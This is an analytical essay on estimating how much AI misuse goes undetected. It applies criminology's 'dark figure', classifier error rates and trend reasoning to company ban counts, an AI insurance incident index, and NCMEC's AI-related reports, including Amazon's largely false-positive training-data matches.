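# Estimating how much AI misuse goes undetected

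## What a count of caught cases contains and leaves out

AI misuse is a person's use of an AI system to do harm or to break its provider's rules. It includes fraud, malware and fake intimate images, as well as simpler breaches such as using a chatbot from a country where its maker does not offer it. AI companies publish abuse reports, which describe the accounts, networks or content they acted against. Other groups keep incident trackers, which are public databases of AI harms compiled mostly from news articles and submissions. Both contain only caught cases, meaning cases that a detector, victim, journalist or investigator noticed and recorded. Estimating how much misuse went unrecorded is a statistical problem, and most of the methods for it come from fields where the problem arose earlier, especially criminology.

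Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that figure alone does not show whether it caught most misusers or only a small fraction of them. Far more accounts could have misused Claude, because the company cannot ban an account for misuse it didn't notice. The count could also include many accounts that harmed no one, since accounts can be banned for breaching the terms of service or the rules on supported countries, and the company reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the same six months. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason or give its total number of accounts.

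### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for the number of cases that happened but that nobody recorded. Haverkamp (2020), in *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*, traces the German word *Dunkelziffer* to a 1908 work by Shigema Oba, who took it from the English term. By the end of the nineteenth century, according to the encyclopedia article *Statistics*, many critics had already objected that court and prison records were incomplete measures of crime. Yet German social statisticians of the 1920s still mostly believed that recorded and unrecorded crime hardly differed, as Hefendehl (2026) recounts in *Das Dunkelfeld*, until research from the English-speaking world changed their minds.

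Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, define the dark figure as the occurrences that count as crime by some criterion but do not appear in the statistics of whichever agency supplied the data. A dark figure therefore always depends on a particular set of records. If a bank logs a scam but the company whose model wrote the scam messages never learns of it, the case is part of the company's dark figure but not the bank's.

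Cases go missing from the records in different ways, and it helps to keep these apart.

Some offences go unnoticed. Haverkamp describes an "absolute" dark figure, made up of offences that the people involved do not perceive as crimes, do not remember, or will not disclose even to a researcher. Other German criminologists use the term only for acts that went completely unnoticed. Hefendehl adds that even dark-figure research cannot reach the absolute dark figure. AI misuse probably includes many such cases, because victims can know they were harmed without knowing that AI was involved. For example, someone who loses money to a well-written phishing email can report the theft without knowing that a language model wrote the email.

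Other offences somebody notices and does not report. Here there is good evidence on ordinary crime, because the United States runs a yearly survey that asks a sample of households what happened to them, whether or not they told the police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* put the share of violent victimizations that reached the police at almost half. The average conceals a wide spread:

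| Offence | Share reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Robbery | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% |
| Simple assault | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% |

A police file with 73 robberies and 24 rapes would, at these rates, stand for a hundred of each. Anyone who read the file as a picture of crime would conclude that robbery was three times as common. (Even this assumes that the police write down every report, and that people tell the survey everything. Haverkamp is clear that surveys, like police statistics, capture only an extract of the crime that takes place.)

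Some offences are reported but never recorded. *Measuring Crime*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, includes these in the dark figure along with unreported offences. Criminologists have not settled on a term for them. Haverkamp mentions one author who calls them the "twilight figure" and another who includes them in the dark figure. The broader usage suits AI misuse better, since abuse reports leave out complaints that never get past a support queue as well as misuse that nobody reported.

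A survey can find offences that victims kept to themselves, and an audit of a company's inbox can find complaints that staff never logged, but neither will find much of the misuse that no one saw. All three losses lower the detection probability, the chance that a real case is caught, because a case has to get through every step to be counted. The robbery and rape figures also show why it would be risky to use one detection probability for all misuse. There is little reason to expect a propaganda network, a fake nude and a question about pathogens to have the same chance of discovery.

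### What the flags add up to

A count of flagged accounts leaves out undetected misuse, but it also includes accounts that did nothing wrong, so it can be lower or higher than the number of accounts that misused the system.

How large the errors are depends on two properties of whoever or whatever does the labelling. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or a human reviewer labels as cases. Specificity is the share of innocent items that the classifier or reviewer labels as innocent. One minus the specificity is therefore the false alarm rate. Put together:

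flags = (real cases × sensitivity) + (innocent items × (1 − specificity))

Prevalence is the share of all items that involve misuse, and it determines how many items go into each bracket. When misuse is rare, nearly all items go into the second bracket.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2,000 belong to misusers, a prevalence of 0.2%. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 30% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% (a specificity of 99.9%). It flags 2,000 × 0.30 = 600 misuser accounts and misses the other 1,400. It also flags 998,000 × 0.001 = 998 innocent accounts. The company sees 1,598 flags and cannot tell from the flags alone which 600 are correct.

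The count of 1,598 is close to the true figure of 2,000 only by coincidence, because the 998 innocent accounts flagged offset most of the 1,400 misusers missed. The agreement disappears when the number of misusers changes. If the platform had no misusers, the same classifier would still flag 1,000 accounts. If it had 4,000, the classifier would flag 1,200 of them plus 996 innocent accounts, for a total of 2,196. The count would rise by only 37% even though the number of misusers had doubled.

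Checking the flags by hand does not fix the total either. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases among the flags and clear 95% of the innocent accounts. That leaves 540 misusers and about 50 innocent people, or about 590 accounts. More than nine in ten of these accounts belong on the list, so the company can avoid more wrongful bans, but the count is now much further from the true total of 2,000 than the unchecked number of flags was.

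The deeper difficulty is that an outsider sees the total and none of the inputs. Very different platforms, all with 1,000,000 accounts, would report the same 1,598 flags:

| Misusers | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Misusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 | 90% | 0.1% | 599 | 999 | 66 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 0.1% | 600 | 998 | 1,400 |
| 5,327 | 30% | 0% | 1,598 | 0 | 3,729 |
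| 12,204 | 5% | 0.1% | 610 | 988 | 11,594 |

Across the rows of the table, the true number of misusers varies by a factor of eighteen, and the number missed varies by far more. Someone who knew the sensitivity and specificity could estimate the true number from the count of caught cases, but when misuse is rare, even small errors in those two values would change the estimate greatly.

Sensitivity describes a single classifier or reviewer, while detection probability covers every way a case might come to light, including a victim's complaint or a tip to a reporter. The two are equal in this example because the classifier is the only means of detection. On a real platform, the other routes can raise detection probability well above the sensitivity of any single tool. Detection probability can also be lower than a classifier's sensitivity, for instance when a good classifier runs on only some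 of the traffic.

### Unit, definition and denominator

People reporting AI misuse often disagree on what to count, and the choice can change a number by several orders of magnitude. The discussion so far assumes that they agree.

A count of caught cases depends first on the unit. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of extracting Claude's capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's figures of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. The same conduct counts as three cases of misuse if the unit is the laboratory, or over 16 million if it is the exchange. No unit is correct for every purpose. Someone deciding how many investigators to hire might want to count campaigns, while someone estimating how much capability leaked would count exchanges.

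Companies most readily publish counts of accounts, which are a poor measure of how many people are involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When the company bans an account, the operators replace it, so a single operator can add to the ban count repeatedly, and faster enforcement can increase bans even when the amount of misuse stays the same. The network also mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests, so some of the conversations in a banned account may have been ordinary.

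A count of misuse also needs a clear definition, because an attempt, a rule violation and a harm are different things. A person who asks for working malware and is refused has made an attempt and probably broken the provider's rules, but has harmed nobody by it. A person who translates a recipe from an unsupported country has broken a rule without any harmful purpose. Survey researchers draw such boundaries very precisely. The burglary question in Germany's 2012 victimisation survey, which Haverkamp reproduces, covers only break-ins to the respondent's flat in the past five years in which someone stole or tried to steal something. It excludes cellars, attics, garages, garden sheds and arbours. Few published figures on AI misuse come with a definition this precise.

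Biderman and Reiss describe an old dispute between "realists", who wanted statistics to capture as much as possible of the crime that really takes place, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only in terms of an organised, legitimate response to it. Each view fits some kinds of AI misuse, and a ban count adds those kinds together. A fraud against a pensioner happened whether or not any company has a policy on fraud, so it makes sense to ask how many such frauds there were. A breach of a supported-region policy exists only because a company wrote the policy, and the company could abolish the whole category by changing its list of regions.

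The definition of a case can also introduce selection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including those in which people only tried to use Claude maliciously. The company states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are valuable as descriptions of what some attackers do, but counting them by type wouldn't show which misuse is most common.

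A count of caught cases also leaves out the total they are drawn from, and prevalence can't be calculated without that denominator. If Anthropic had a hypothetical 100 million accounts, 11.4 million bans would be 11.4% of them; if it had a hypothetical billion, they would be about 1.1%. Even with a real total, the rate would depend on whether it counted accounts ever opened, accounts open on a given day or accounts used during the half-year. These would give very different rates for a platform that blocks thousands of automated sign-ups before their first message.

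Anthropic has since published a figure that does have a denominator. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. This share of revenue cannot be converted into a share of accounts or conversations, because one large business customer may bring in more than a great many small ones and a banned free account brings in nothing. Nor does it mean that 5% to 7% of paid use was misuse, since a customer who broke a rule once may have followed the rules for the rest of the year. The estimate also covers only customers the company identified, so dividing by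 total revenue gives a rate for caught cases and the dark figure of undetected misuse remains unknown.

### Five views on what to do with caught cases

For Biderman and Reiss, the main question about any new way of uncovering the dark figure of undetected cases was which cases it selects, more than how many it reveals. Five views on AI misuse differ over that selection. The first is that caught cases show the trend, because if detectors miss roughly the same share every year, the count rises and falls with misuse even though its level is wrong. The second is that caught cases mostly measure the detectors, because a new tool, a larger team or a rewritten rule can change the count while users' behaviour stays the same. The third favours capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists of it. Its supporters hold that the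 overlap between detectors shows how much all of them missed. A fourth, stricter view accepts a rate only from a random sample, in which every account or conversation had a known, non-zero chance of selection, whether or not any detector had flagged it. The fifth is that researchers have to ask people what they have done (a self-report survey) or what others have done to them (a victim survey), since some misuse leaves nothing recognisable in a company's logs.

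## The view that caught cases show the trend

The first view depends on detectors missing about the same share of cases every year. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, made the same assumption in 1831 when he used French court records to study how crime varies with age. In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (English edition, 1984), he concedes that the total number of crimes will probably never be known, and says crime statistics would be useless without "a relationship pretty nearly invariable" between the offences that courts judge and all the offences committed.

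Quetelet thought this ratio varied by crime. In a well-policed society it would be close to one for murder, because people rarely disappear without anyone noticing. It might be lower for poisoning and very low for minor thefts. He said the ratio depends on how actively the authorities pursue offenders, how carefully offenders hide, how reluctant victims are to complain, and whether victims know they have been wronged. If these four factors stay the same, the ratio does too.

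His evidence was the regularity of the court figures. Every year between 7,000 and 7,300 people came before the French criminal tribunals, which convicted 61 in every 100, and about 170,000 came before the lower courts, which convicted 85 in every 100. He inferred that the offences nobody knew about must be just as regular. That doesn't quite follow, because a steady count could result either from steady crime and steady detection or from courts that had room for only about 7,000 defendants a year, however much crime there was.

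Quetelet had a better argument when he compared age groups. Men aged 21 to 25 appeared in the theft records about five times for every three appearances by men aged 35 to 40. The records held only the thefts that reached a court, but he argued that the courts were as likely to miss a theft by a younger man as one by an older man, so the omissions would not change the ratio. The same reasoning works for comparing two years, provided that a case was as likely to come to light in one year as in the other.

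### What has to stay constant

Leaving false flags aside, the number of caught cases is the true number multiplied by the detection probability. Dividing one year by another gives:

caught₂ / caught₁ = (true₂ / true₁) × (detection₂ / detection₁)

If the company catches the same share of cases in both years, the last term is one and the count changes by the same factor as misuse, whether that share is 2% or 80%. This is the view's main attraction, because hardly anyone knows the share and the comparison doesn't require it.

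Caught cases may not show the trend in misuse if the detection rate can change. Suppose a company caught 1,000 misusers last year and 2,000 this year, and its detection rate is known only to have been between 10% and 30% in each year.

- If detection rose from 10% to 30%, there were 10,000 misusers last year and about 6,700 this year. Misuse fell by a third.
- If detection fell from 30% to 10%, there were about 3,300 last year and 20,000 this year. Misuse rose sixfold.

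Catches doubled in both cases. If the highest plausible detection probability is three times the lowest, catches have to more than triple before anyone can be sure that misuse rose. Knowing that the detection probability changed little helps far more than knowing its level. If it rose or fell by no more than 20% of its starting value and catches doubled, then misuse grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.5, even if that starting value could be anywhere from 1% to 80%.

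A total can mislead even when the detection rate for each type of misuse stays constant. Suppose a company catches half of all spammers and 5% of all fraudsters. With 1,000 of each, it catches 550 people. The next year there are 800 spammers and 3,000 fraudsters, and it catches 400 and 150, again 550 in total. The number of misusers has nearly doubled, but the number caught is the same. A published total is therefore safe to read as a trend only if Quetelet's ratio holds for each offence separately and the mix of offences is stable.

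### How closely police records have followed the victim survey

The United States is a good place to test the assumption because it has both police records, which the FBI compiles, and the yearly household survey of victims. Over long periods the two mostly agree. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, compare them from 1993 to 2023 and find similar long-term trends for serious violence, burglary and car theft. Lynch and Addington, in *Understanding Crime Statistics*, describe the two as mostly consistent over the preceding decades, with periods of divergence. They add that the two rarely match under strict definitions of agreement but match more often under looser ones.

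Police-recorded property crime fell 28% from 2015 to 2024, according to Remrey and Tinney (2026) in *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*. The survey's rate fell 12%, from 110.7 to 97.6 per 1,000 households. Police records therefore showed the right direction, but a fall more than twice as large as the survey's. The two sources don't cover quite the same crimes, since the police also record thefts from shops. Part of the gap arose because victims reported a smaller share of these crimes to the police, about 35% in 2015 and 31% in 2024.

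Serious violence went less well:

| Year | Survey rate per 1,000 | Police rate per 1,000 | Police rate ÷ survey rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 0.54 |
| 2018 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 0.43 |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 0.68 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0.41 |
| 2024 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 0.42 |

The rates come from Remrey and Tinney, and the last column is a rough proxy for detection. It is rough because the police figures include murders and victims under 12, which the survey leaves out. The values in that column vary by a factor of about 1.7, while the police rate changed by less than a tenth. Someone with only the police figures would have concluded that serious violence was flat for ten years.

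The two measures diverged most in 2022, when the FBI reported that violent crime had fallen by 2% since 2021 and the survey showed a rise of 75%. A brief from the Council on Criminal Justice, *Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down*, suggested that victims might have reported fewer crimes to the police. A drop in reporting can explain only a small part of the gap, because the survey also asks victims whether they went to the police, and the rate of violence they said they had reported rose by about 60%.

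Much of the rest probably comes from how the two sources work. The survey assigns a crime to the year of the interview, which can be the year after the crime. When Lauritsen and Lopez assigned crimes to the year they happened, the survey's 2021 rate rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per 1,000, which makes the jump in 2022 smaller. In 2021, the FBI also stopped accepting an older reporting format, and the population covered by its police data fell from about 95% to about 65%. The survey also has a wide margin of error. The crime analyst Jeff Asher, in *The UCR vs NCVS Conundrum*, counted victims instead of incidents and found a 36% rise, with a plausible range from 11% to 67%.

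So some of the disagreement is sampling error in the survey, and police records may be a better guide to the trend than the table suggests. But the two series have also diverged for much longer than a year. For aggravated assault, Rosenfeld (2009), in *Explaining the Divergence Between UCR and NCVS Aggravated Assault Trends*, describes police figures that rose through the 1980s and then flattened, while the survey's figures were flat and then fell. Sampling error can't explain a divergence that lasted two decades. Some of the agreement may also come from changes in detection. *Explaining the UCR-NCVS Convergence*, a statistical study of 1973 to 2008, finds that growth in police staff, a redesign of the survey and changing attitudes to crime and the police may have helped bring the two series together.

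### An index of AI incidents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful version of this argument about AI. The paper is for insurers, who want to know whether AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use, much as road safety experts track deaths per mile driven. Its incidents include errors and legal disputes as well as misuse, so the result is not a misuse rate, but the same reasoning would apply to one.

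1. No dataset gives the absolute rate of incidents, so they ask only whether incidents are growing faster or slower than usage.
2. They build an incident index from four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits over generative AI. The companies' disclosures cover things like banned accounts, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material.
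3. They divide each series by its own value for 2023, where there is one, and average the results. By 2025 the index stands at 3.77 times its 2023 level.
4. They do the same for usage, with figures such as ChatGPT's weekly users and business spending on AI models. That index reaches 19.26.
5. Incidents per unit of usage have therefore dropped to 3.77 / 19.26, or 19.6% of the 2023 level.
6. They repeat the calculation with one or two series left out. The ratio falls in 44 of 45 versions.
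7. They name the biases in each series and argue about which way these push the result.

The biases matter most here:

| Series | Bias | Effect on the incident index, according to Trout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | More public attention brings more reports | Raises it |
| AI Incident Database | Routine incidents attract less coverage | Lowers it, and probably outweighs the effect of attention |
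| Company disclosures | More investment in detection finds more violations | Raises it |
| Company disclosures | They include harms that the company prevented | Raises it |
| OpenAI's notices under EU law | Several users may report the same incident | Raises it |
| Lawsuits | Filings depend on the legal market as well as on harm | No direction given |

Trout and colleagues conclude that where a bias inflates the incident index, the real decline is steeper than the measured one. They call the overall result directional but not definitive.

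### When the direction of a bias is enough

Everyone agrees that caught cases undercount misuse, but knowing this doesn't help estimate the trend. In the example of the company whose catches doubled, both histories had an undercount in both years. If the share of misuse that gets caught stays constant, the undercount cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. Estimating the trend therefore requires knowing whether that share rose or fell.

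If that much is known, the trend equation gives a one-sided answer:

| | Detection improved | Detection got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Catches rose** | Misuse rose by less than catches did, or fell | Misuse rose by more than catches did |
| **Catches fell** | Misuse fell by more than catches did | Misuse fell by less than catches did, or rose |

In two of the four cells, the direction of the change in catches is enough to show whether misuse rose or fell. In the other two, the answer also depends on the size of the change. Unfortunately, one of those two is the top left cell, where catches rise and detection improves, and this is very common for a company building up its safety team.

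Part of the argument for the insurance index relies on the level of a bias when only its change matters. Duplicate notices and prevented harms inflate the incident count every year, but each series is divided by its own starting value, so a constant share of them cancels out. They make the result conservative only if their share of the count was growing. The point about investment in detection is sounder, because if OpenAI and Anthropic did get better at finding violations, their counts grew faster than the violations did.

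The AI Incident Database points the other way, but the conclusion depends on how much the chance of recording an incident changed. If the index is treated as a single count, a drop in that chance by a factor of about five, for example from 30% in 2023 to 6% in 2025, would mean that incidents per unit of usage stayed flat. Reports in the database alone only about doubled, so for that series the drop would have to be nearly tenfold. A drop that large is hard to believe for deaths, which still make the news. It is easier to believe for a chatbot's embarrassing mistake, which was news in 2023 but is now hardly worth posting about.

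Leaving out series one or two at a time does little to settle this, because it cannot reveal a bias that the remaining series share. The ratio rises in only one version, which leaves out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits and so relies on company disclosures alone. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023, which is reasonable, since that version of the index reaches 145.8 times its starting level. Still, the finding depends on keeping at least one of the two excluded series. They suspect that underreporting is growing in one of these, and they don't state the direction of the bias in the other.

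The size of the measured change also matters, because a trend based on a fivefold gap between incidents and usage can hold despite large errors. Trout and colleagues also compare OpenAI's disclosures with its message volume, which is closer to what someone studying misuse would want. From 2024 to 2025, disclosures grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so disclosures per message fell by only 12.5%. If OpenAI's chance of catching a violation had also fallen by an eighth, that would account for the whole decline, and violations per message would not have changed.

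### Where the view is safest

The count is most trustworthy as a trend when the same detector applies the same rules to the same population over a short interval.

The American survey shows how a change in measurement can distort a trend. It switched fully to a new questionnaire in 2025, after running both the old and new versions in 2024. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that property crime on the new questionnaire fell by 19%, from 138.0 crimes per 1,000 households in 2024 to 111.2 in 2025. The old questionnaire gave only 97.6 for 2024, so comparing that figure with the new one for 2025 would show a 14% rise instead. The new version also counts vandalism, but that accounts for only about 10 of the 40 extra crimes per 1,000 households in 2024. With a consistent questionnaire, the survey also shows a 25% fall in serious violence in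 2025, and the FBI figures reported by WYDaily (2026) likewise work out to a fall in violent crime of about 10%.

A rule change can distort a count just as badly. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that let people make their shared chats discoverable, and it removed the existing links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year, and Trout and colleagues had to exclude them so that they would not dominate the count. An outsider can correct for such a change only if the company's report lists it separately. A new free tier or a launch in another country changes who uses the product, and may bring in people whose misuse is easier or harder to spot.

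A short interval helps because small changes in detection accumulate. If detection can shift by up to 10% a year, then after five years it could be 61% higher than it was, or 41% lower. In the American record, police figures and the survey agreed over decades but differed in single years, which seems to suggest the opposite. But serious violence fell so far after the early 1990s that the decline would be visible even if detection had changed a good deal, and the single-year differences are partly due to the survey's small samples and its dating of crimes. A company that counts every flag from one unchanged classifier doesn't have those two problems. If its weekly flags for one kind of misuse rose from 2,000 to 6,000 with no change to the product or the rules, the simplest explanation would be that this kind of misuse had increased.

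Even then, the company can't control how carefully misusers hide, which was one of the factors on Quetelet's list and can change quickly. If misusers learn to avoid an unchanged classifier, its count will fall while misuse stays the same or grows. A sudden rise in flags is therefore somewhat better evidence of a real change in misuse than a sudden fall.

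## The view that caught cases mostly measure the detectors

Supporters of the second view think that detectors rarely stay the same for long, so a count of caught cases mostly reflects how people looked for them. The sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel gave the argument its best-known form in *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963). Other sociologists already knew that official figures were flawed. Robert Merton objected to the layers of error in them and thought they measured the wrong variables, according to djjr-courses' *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics*, course notes on the paper.

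Kitsuse and Cicourel's more basic objection was that particular organisations compile the statistics, so a sociologist has to explain a crime rate by how those organisations define and process offenders. They argued that the processes that produce behaviour may differ from the processes that produce rates.

Suppose two chatbot companies each have 2,000 users who ask for working malware. One company bans anyone who asks. The other warns users and bans them only on their third request, which 150 of them make. The first company reports about thirteen times as many bans because its policy is stricter, even though the same number of users asked for malware at both companies.

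Taken to its conclusion, this argument makes the dark figure irrelevant. If a rate measures what an organisation does, then 2,000 bans is a good measure of the stricter company's policy, however many cases it missed. That may be enough for someone who studies policing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many people are writing malware. A weaker version of the argument is more useful for AI misuse and easier to check. It is that when a count changes a lot, the main reason is usually a change in detection, which is the second ratio in the trend equation.

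### Why counts rise

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025. About 99% came from technology companies, which must by law report cases they become aware of.

A change in that law produced one of the largest recent increases. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year of the new duty, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes this twelvefold increase in reports to the law, and says it is starting to see "a more realistic reflection" of how many children are trafficked online.

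Counts can also rise because companies put more effort into reporting. Reports of sadistic online exploitation, in which violent groups push children to harm themselves and others, more than doubled in 2025 to over 3,000. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes this largely to "enhanced industry reporting". More staff can also raise the count, as growth in American police forces may have raised recorded crime.

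Some companies send NCMEC irrelevant or mistaken reports, which raise the total without any additional abuse. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, Discord reported adult content and gore, and a Meta tool for spotting users who lie about their age produced false positives.

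The CyberTipline is especially sensitive to such changes because a few companies file most of the reports. More than 2,000 companies have registered, but only about 300 filed a report in 2025, and five of those filed more than three-quarters of the total.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If these figures showed the trend in misuse, misuse would have grown about 320-fold in two years.

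Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, which came from screening data to train its AI models. Before training, the company scanned billions of items from the public web for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It removed anything that matched and reported the matches through an account called Amazon AI Services. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star's reprint of Bloomberg's investigation, recounts that an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg none of the company's reports were of AI-generated material. Even if every match had been correct, the reports would have been of existing images of real victims that Amazon came across while collecting data, not of AI misuse.

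Nearly all the matches were also wrong. Amazon (2026) told Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that when people later reviewed the 1,098,047 matches, they confirmed only 4,376, or one in 251. The company retracted the other 1,093,671. Its tool compared files with a database of known abuse images by their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. To recognise cropped or compressed copies, a tool must also accept fingerprints that are merely similar, and someone has to choose how similar. Amazon's spokesperson said the company intentionally used "an over-inclusive threshold", which "yields a high percentage of false positives".

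A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, because leaving abuse images in could do serious harm, while an AI developer loses very little by discarding a million harmless pictures from a collection of billions. Even a good tool can make a million mistakes at that scale. If Amazon scanned two billion items (it has said only "billions"), its false alarm rate was about 0.05%.

The threshold was much less suitable for reporting crimes, at least without a human check. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). If it had done so in 2025, it would have filed about 4,400 of these reports instead of 1.1 million, using the same scanner on the same web pages.

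Investigators couldn't act on the reports because they named no suspect or location. NCMEC told Grassley in a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2026) that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable". Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the channel in 2024. The data came from third parties, and Amazon said it kept the channel separate so that these reports wouldn't dilute its other reports. But NCMEC said an Amazon representative told it that the company had deliberately designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user.

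Amazon could evidently have provided more. In January 2026 it said it lacked the data for an actionable report, but by April it had given NCMEC the available web addresses for the images it had confirmed.

### The checkbox and the headlines

Amazon's reports ended up in the AI statistics because of a checkbox. The CyberTipline form has a single box for AI, labelled "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, it means that a file contains content believed to be AI-generated. In practice companies tick it for several reasons, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had learned from interviews with AI companies, other platforms and NCMEC. In her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she points out that a ticked box can refer to:

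- a new AI-generated image
- a text prompt asking for one
- a real abuse image that a user tried to upload with a prompt
- a real abuse image in training data

Unless the company explains itself in a free-text field, nobody reading the report can tell which it was.

In July 2025, The New York Times published NCMEC's figures for the first half of the year under a headline which said that AI-made abuse images were "flooding" the internet. Companies had sent NCMEC 485,000 AI-related reports, including 380,000 from Amazon. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that the newspaper added a correction the next day, explaining that the figure also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong, because Amazon's reports, 78% of the total, were neither AI-generated images nor attempts to make them.

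Others repeated the mistake or made it worse. NCMEC published a blog post about an "alarming increase" without breaking down the reports. Fight the New Drug, an advocacy group, reported in *NCMEC's 2025 Report* (2025) that AI exploitation was "up 6,000%". In December, Coffren (2025) testified to senators on behalf of NCMEC that the organization had released mid-year figures for the first time to warn the public of "dramatic increases" in several crimes, including the use of generative AI to exploit children.

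The earlier interpretation persisted after Bloomberg published Amazon's explanation on 29 January 2026. On 2 March, Grassley (2026) wrote to NCMEC that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing", citing as evidence a slightly different half-year figure of 440,419 reports. His letter also cites the Bloomberg story in a question about training data.

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg's story appeared, asking it to correct the public misunderstanding and to redesign the form so that companies could easily state AI's role in each case. NCMEC replied almost at once that it was in the early stages of a multi-year upgrade that would allow more detailed reports. But it said that companies decide almost entirely what to put in them, so the usefulness of even a very good form would depend on their answers. It added that Amazon had supplied neither the files nor their hashes, and that it had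 learned of the false positives only the week before.

Both have a point. A better form would have let Amazon record that it was scanning training data, but someone would still have had to look at the matches to show that they were wrong. NCMEC also had reason to ask questions sooner, because reports from Amazon AI Services had risen from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day. NCMEC's definition of "generative AI nexus" was still unclear in June 2026, when another senator, Ossoff (2026), asked it to define the term, which it had been using in its counts for three years.

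### What remains without Amazon

NCMEC published a breakdown of the other 2025 reports in March 2026. All the figures are minimums:

| What the report described | Reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
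| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, 70,000 short of the 400,000 that should remain after subtracting Amazon's reports. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page raises the last row to more than 200,000, which closes the gap. It also gives the total for 2025 as "more than 400,000" and no longer mentions Amazon. NCMEC therefore does not know what AI was used for in about half of the reports in the revised total.

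NCMEC also says that 182,000 reports involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM, which matches the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. Four-fifths of these reports are in the row with no text prompts. NCMEC describes that row loosely enough that it might include people who uploaded an existing image and got nothing new back.

How much the reports grew depends on which of these figures one uses:

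| Reports counted in 2025 | Number | Multiple of the 2024 total (67,000) |
|---|---|---|
| All with an AI connection | 1.5 million | 22 |
| All except Amazon AI Services | 400,000 | 6 |
| Users possessing, generating or trying to generate | 182,000 | 2.7 |

The lower two multiples are probably too small, because they compare only some of the 2025 reports with all of the 2024 reports. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of these counted as AI-related, everyone else filed only about 36,000 AI-related reports that year, and their reports grew elevenfold in 2025.

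Removing Amazon therefore leaves a large increase. Pfefferkorn overcorrected when she wrote that "there never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM". She relied partly on Fallon McNulty, the head of the CyberTipline, who had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from other companies came in "really, really small volumes". McNulty may have been talking only about training data. But even the half-year figures included 105,000 AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon, more than NCMEC had received from all sources in 2024.

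That is still an increase in reports, and changes in detection could account for some of it. X.AI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, filed more than 135,000 CyberTipline reports in 2025. If most of them were connected to AI, X.AI filed about a third of the 400,000, and a change in its detection alone could have affected the total.

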